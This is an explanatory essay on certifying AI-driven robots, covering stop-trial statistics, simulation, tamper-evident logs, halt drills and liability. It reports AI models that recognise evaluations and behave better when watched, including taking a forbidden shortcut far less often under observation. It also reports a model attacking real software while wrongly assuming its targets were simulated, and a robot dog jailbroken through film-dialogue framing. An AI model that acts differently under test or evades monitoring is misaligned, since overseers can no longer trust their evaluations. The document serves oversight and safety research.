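| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failed stops at that rate if 10,000 robots halt at once | Chance of at least one |
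|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 on average | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 on average | Almost 100% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 on average | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 on average | 10% |

If each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to stop, and failures are independent, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) that at least one robot in a fleet of 10,000 will keep moving when the whole fleet should stop. That may be acceptable if someone nearby can press the robot's own stop button.

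At two minutes each, 30,000 stops take 1,000 hours, so ten robots working round the clock could finish in just over four days. Making the trials varied enough is harder. If 1% of stops in the hospitals happen on ramps and the robot always falls there, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 100, but 30,000 perfect stops on a level floor would not reveal it. The trials should match the mix of places where the robots will work, with extra trials where a failure would do the most harm.

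The last column also assumes that robots fail independently. In a fleet of 10,000, an average of one failure in 10,000 stops could mean that one robot keeps moving in a typical fleet-wide halt, or that a fault in their shared software keeps all of them moving in one halt out of 10,000. Tests on single robots give the same result in both cases.

A robot's decisions are harder to test than its stops, because someone has to set up a new scene each time and some scenes are too dangerous to stage. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect the safety case to rely heavily on evidence gathered outside ordinary work, such as question-and-answer tests and simulation. They recommend combining many of these imperfect tests with a limited number of real-world ones.

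Suppose a robot makes a dangerous choice in 2% of 100,000 simulated tasks. The manufacturer then repeats 500 of those tasks on a real robot and compares each result with the simulated one. The simulated robot made a dangerous choice in 10 of the 500 tasks and the real one in 15, so the real rate is about one percentage point higher. Adding that to the original 2% gives a best estimate of 3% for a real robot across all 100,000 tasks.

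The more often the simulation agrees with reality, the more it helps. Suppose the real robot failed seven tasks that the simulated one passed, and passed two that the simulated one failed. Adding 100,000 simulations would then reduce the margin of error modestly, from 1.5 percentage points with the real trials alone to about 1.2. A simulator that matched reality more closely would reduce it further, but would still miss any danger that its designers hadn't included.

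### When an AI model recognises a test

These calculations are useful only if the robot behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and the newest AI models often suspect they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases.

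A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic's reviewers, who also examined the model's internal workings, found that awareness of being in a test influenced a real choice in 43% of their audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

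A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a software task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

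If a robot's model behaved this way, a long run of clean trials could be almost useless. Suppose it recognised 96% of the 30,000 trials as tests. Only the other 1,200 would be evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the manufacturer could claim a failure rate below 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised every trial, the manufacturer couldn't claim any limit on its ordinary failure rate.

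Simulation makes the problem worse because it could help a model recognise the test. Simulated kitchens tend to look cleaner than real ones, objects repeat, and liquids may move oddly. A model may also behave worse in a simulation because it concludes that nobody there is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In recreations of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

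Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even though a manufacturer might dismiss it as play-acting. With robots there is a further reason to do so, because a robot that can mistake real people for simulated ones is dangerous at work. A regulator should count bad behaviour in simulation against the robot but give much less credit for good behaviour.

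Regulators could also measure the effect by running the same task with and without a notice that it is a test, as peralice did. If the results differ much, the ordinary trials shouldn't count towards approval. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by using recordings from real wards or making unannounced checks during normal shifts. These methods could still fail if a model gets better at spotting tests. Stop circuits and weak motors work the same way whether or not the robot is being tested, so the strongest robots should depend on them most.

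### What has to continue after approval

Investigators need reliable records of what a robot did. Perlo and colleagues want every AI-driven robot to carry a "black box" that keeps its sensor readings, and if possible its reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. Storage is not an obstacle, since ten minutes of video from four cameras at 5 megabits per second each takes up 1.5 gigabytes.

Privacy is a more serious problem in a hospital, because a stolen recording could show patients undressed. The robot could keep overwriting its video unless an incident occurs, and store only commands, software versions and settings changes for longer.

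The log also has to be hard to alter. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry breaks every later code. If the robot sends its latest code to an outside body every hour, even the manufacturer can't secretly rewrite earlier entries. The AI model could still write a false entry, so a separate recorder should take data directly from the cameras and motors.

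The model's written reasoning is useful but not enough for oversight. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot can produce a sensible-sounding plan and then act against it. Many developers now use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

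**Incident reports** show patterns that no single owner can see. Suppose a robot grabs someone's arm by mistake once in a million working hours. A hospital with 20 robots running round the clock would see this about once in six years and might call it a freak accident. Across 10,000 robots, it would happen about every four days. Manufacturers should have to report near misses as well as injuries, including every time a robot ignores an order to stop. Staff will report more if the regulator punishes them for hiding incidents but not for reporting them honestly. The reports should also rate severity, as Sinha and colleagues recommend for tests, so that one wrong medicine isn't overlooked among a thousand spilled drinks.

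**Halt drills** test every step from the person giving the order to the motors, including parts that laboratory tests leave out. The hospital group could halt one ward's robots first, then all 2,000 at a quiet hour each month, and count how many stop and how long the slowest takes. Drills are good at finding a dead battery or an expired password, but they can't show that a shared fault is rare. Even after 12 successful monthly drills, the group could be 95% confident only that the chance of the whole fleet failing to stop is below about 22% per halt. A second way of halting the robots that shares no software with the first would add more protection than more frequent drills.

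**Updates** can make earlier evidence out of date. Perlo and colleagues note that China has announced rules on remote updates for self-driving vehicles, partly because an update can hide a defect. If an update changes neither the safety controller nor the way the robot lowers itself, the 30,000 stop trials may still count. If an update replaces the planning model, the manufacturer should have to repeat the tests of the robot's decisions. Manufacturers therefore have a good commercial reason to keep the safety controller separate. A regulator could approve urgent security fixes provisionally while the robots do only their simplest jobs.

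**Each permission to work without a person's approval** should cover one task in one kind of place. Suppose nurses check every medicine that robots deliver in a hospital, and the hospital will stop the checks once it is 95% confident that fewer than one delivery in 1,000 is wrong. By the rule of three, the robots would need to make 3,000 deliveries in a row without a mistake, which would take ten days at 300 a day.

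But a nurse standing beside the robot also makes it obvious that the delivery is being checked, and Sinha and colleagues warn that robots might behave differently around observers. The group should therefore keep checking a random sample of deliveries after the robot has left the room and before the patient takes anything. It could bring back full checks whenever 1,000 sampled deliveries include at least two mistakes. If the true rate were still one in 1,000, this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. If the rate had risen to five in 1,000, the rule would catch it 96% of the time. The strict rule is worth having because a missed rise in mistakes could kill a patient, while a false alarm takes up some nursing hours.

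### Who should pay for an injury

A patient who receives the wrong medicine shouldn't have to work out whether the hospital, the robot maker or the developer of the AI model caused the mistake. Barez argues that until regulators assign liability clearly, market pressure will push companies to put fast deployment ahead of careful engineering.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Perlo and colleagues describe it, an authorised company is legally liable while a car drives itself. They recommend naming a responsible entity for other robots too. German law instead makes the "keeper" of a highly automated car, usually someone much like its owner, strictly liable for injuries. This makes it easy to find someone to sue, but Perlo and colleagues object that it leaves out the manufacturer and whoever updated the software.

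For the hospital robots, the company named on the safety certificate could pay the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. That company would normally be the robot maker, which chose the AI model and can change the design. The log would help to divide the cost.

| What went wrong | What the log shows | Who should bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse entered the wrong room | A correct delivery to the room in the order | The hospital |
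| The gripper dropped the cup | A correct command and a faulty movement | The robot maker |
| The planner confused two labels | Clear images and a wrong choice | The model developer, unless it had warned against this use |
| Staff switched off the guardrail | A change of settings and the account that made it | The hospital |
| A visitor tricked the planner | The wording of the request | The visitor, and the robot maker if it had ignored a known weakness |

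Warnings from model developers could make the third case common. Google DeepMind already tells users not to rely on its robot planning model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A robot maker that ignored such a warning and used the model to choose medicines should bear the cost itself. It should usually also bear the cost if it used a model that someone had published for free, since it chose the model and profits from the robot.

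The last case depends on what the maker could have foreseen. Barez and colleagues got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for a bomb by presenting the request as film dialogue. Once such results are public, a manufacturer can hardly call the trick unforeseeable. A visitor may also be unable to pay, so the law should require the certificate holder to carry insurance. Insurers would need the pooled incident reports to set a sensible price.

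### Objections to the framework

The most practical objection is cost. If an hour of testing costs $100 for the robot, the space and a technician, 30,000 two-minute stops cost $100,000. That adds $10 to the price of each robot in a fleet of 10,000, but $2,000 each if the company sells only 50. Tests of decisions would cost more, and the company would have to repeat them for each new planning model. Such rules would favour large manufacturers, which would hurt competition and put more robots under one command. Publicly funded test laboratories could help small companies, and a small trial fleet under close supervision shouldn't need the full set of trials.

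Existing product law might also be enough. Perlo and colleagues accept that more regulation isn't always better, and that safety could become a selling point, as privacy has for Apple. This is a good argument for leaving weak robots with one simple job to ordinary product law. It is weaker for a humanoid in a hospital corridor, because a patient it knocks over didn't choose which robot to buy. Liability also works only if the company can pay, and a faulty update that injured people in hundreds of hospitals on the same day could bankrupt the manufacturer before most of them received anything.

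Delay can also lead to deaths. If robots would prevent 100 deaths a year by taking over dangerous jobs, six months of extra testing would lead to about 50 deaths, and the testing would be justified only if it prevented at least that many. A regulator should therefore let robots start early where the work is very dangerous for people and few people are nearby, such as in a collapsed mine, and collect evidence there. Robots that deliver meals in hospitals can wait for the tests to finish, because porters can do that work safely.

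The hardest objection to answer is a government's fear that strict rules will slow its own robot makers while another country's move ahead. It can apply the same rules to imports, so that foreign manufacturers gain no advantage in its market by skipping the tests. Its own manufacturers may still lose sales in countries with weaker rules. Import rules also don't affect robots that a rival country builds for its own factories or army, which only a limit shared between governments could cover.
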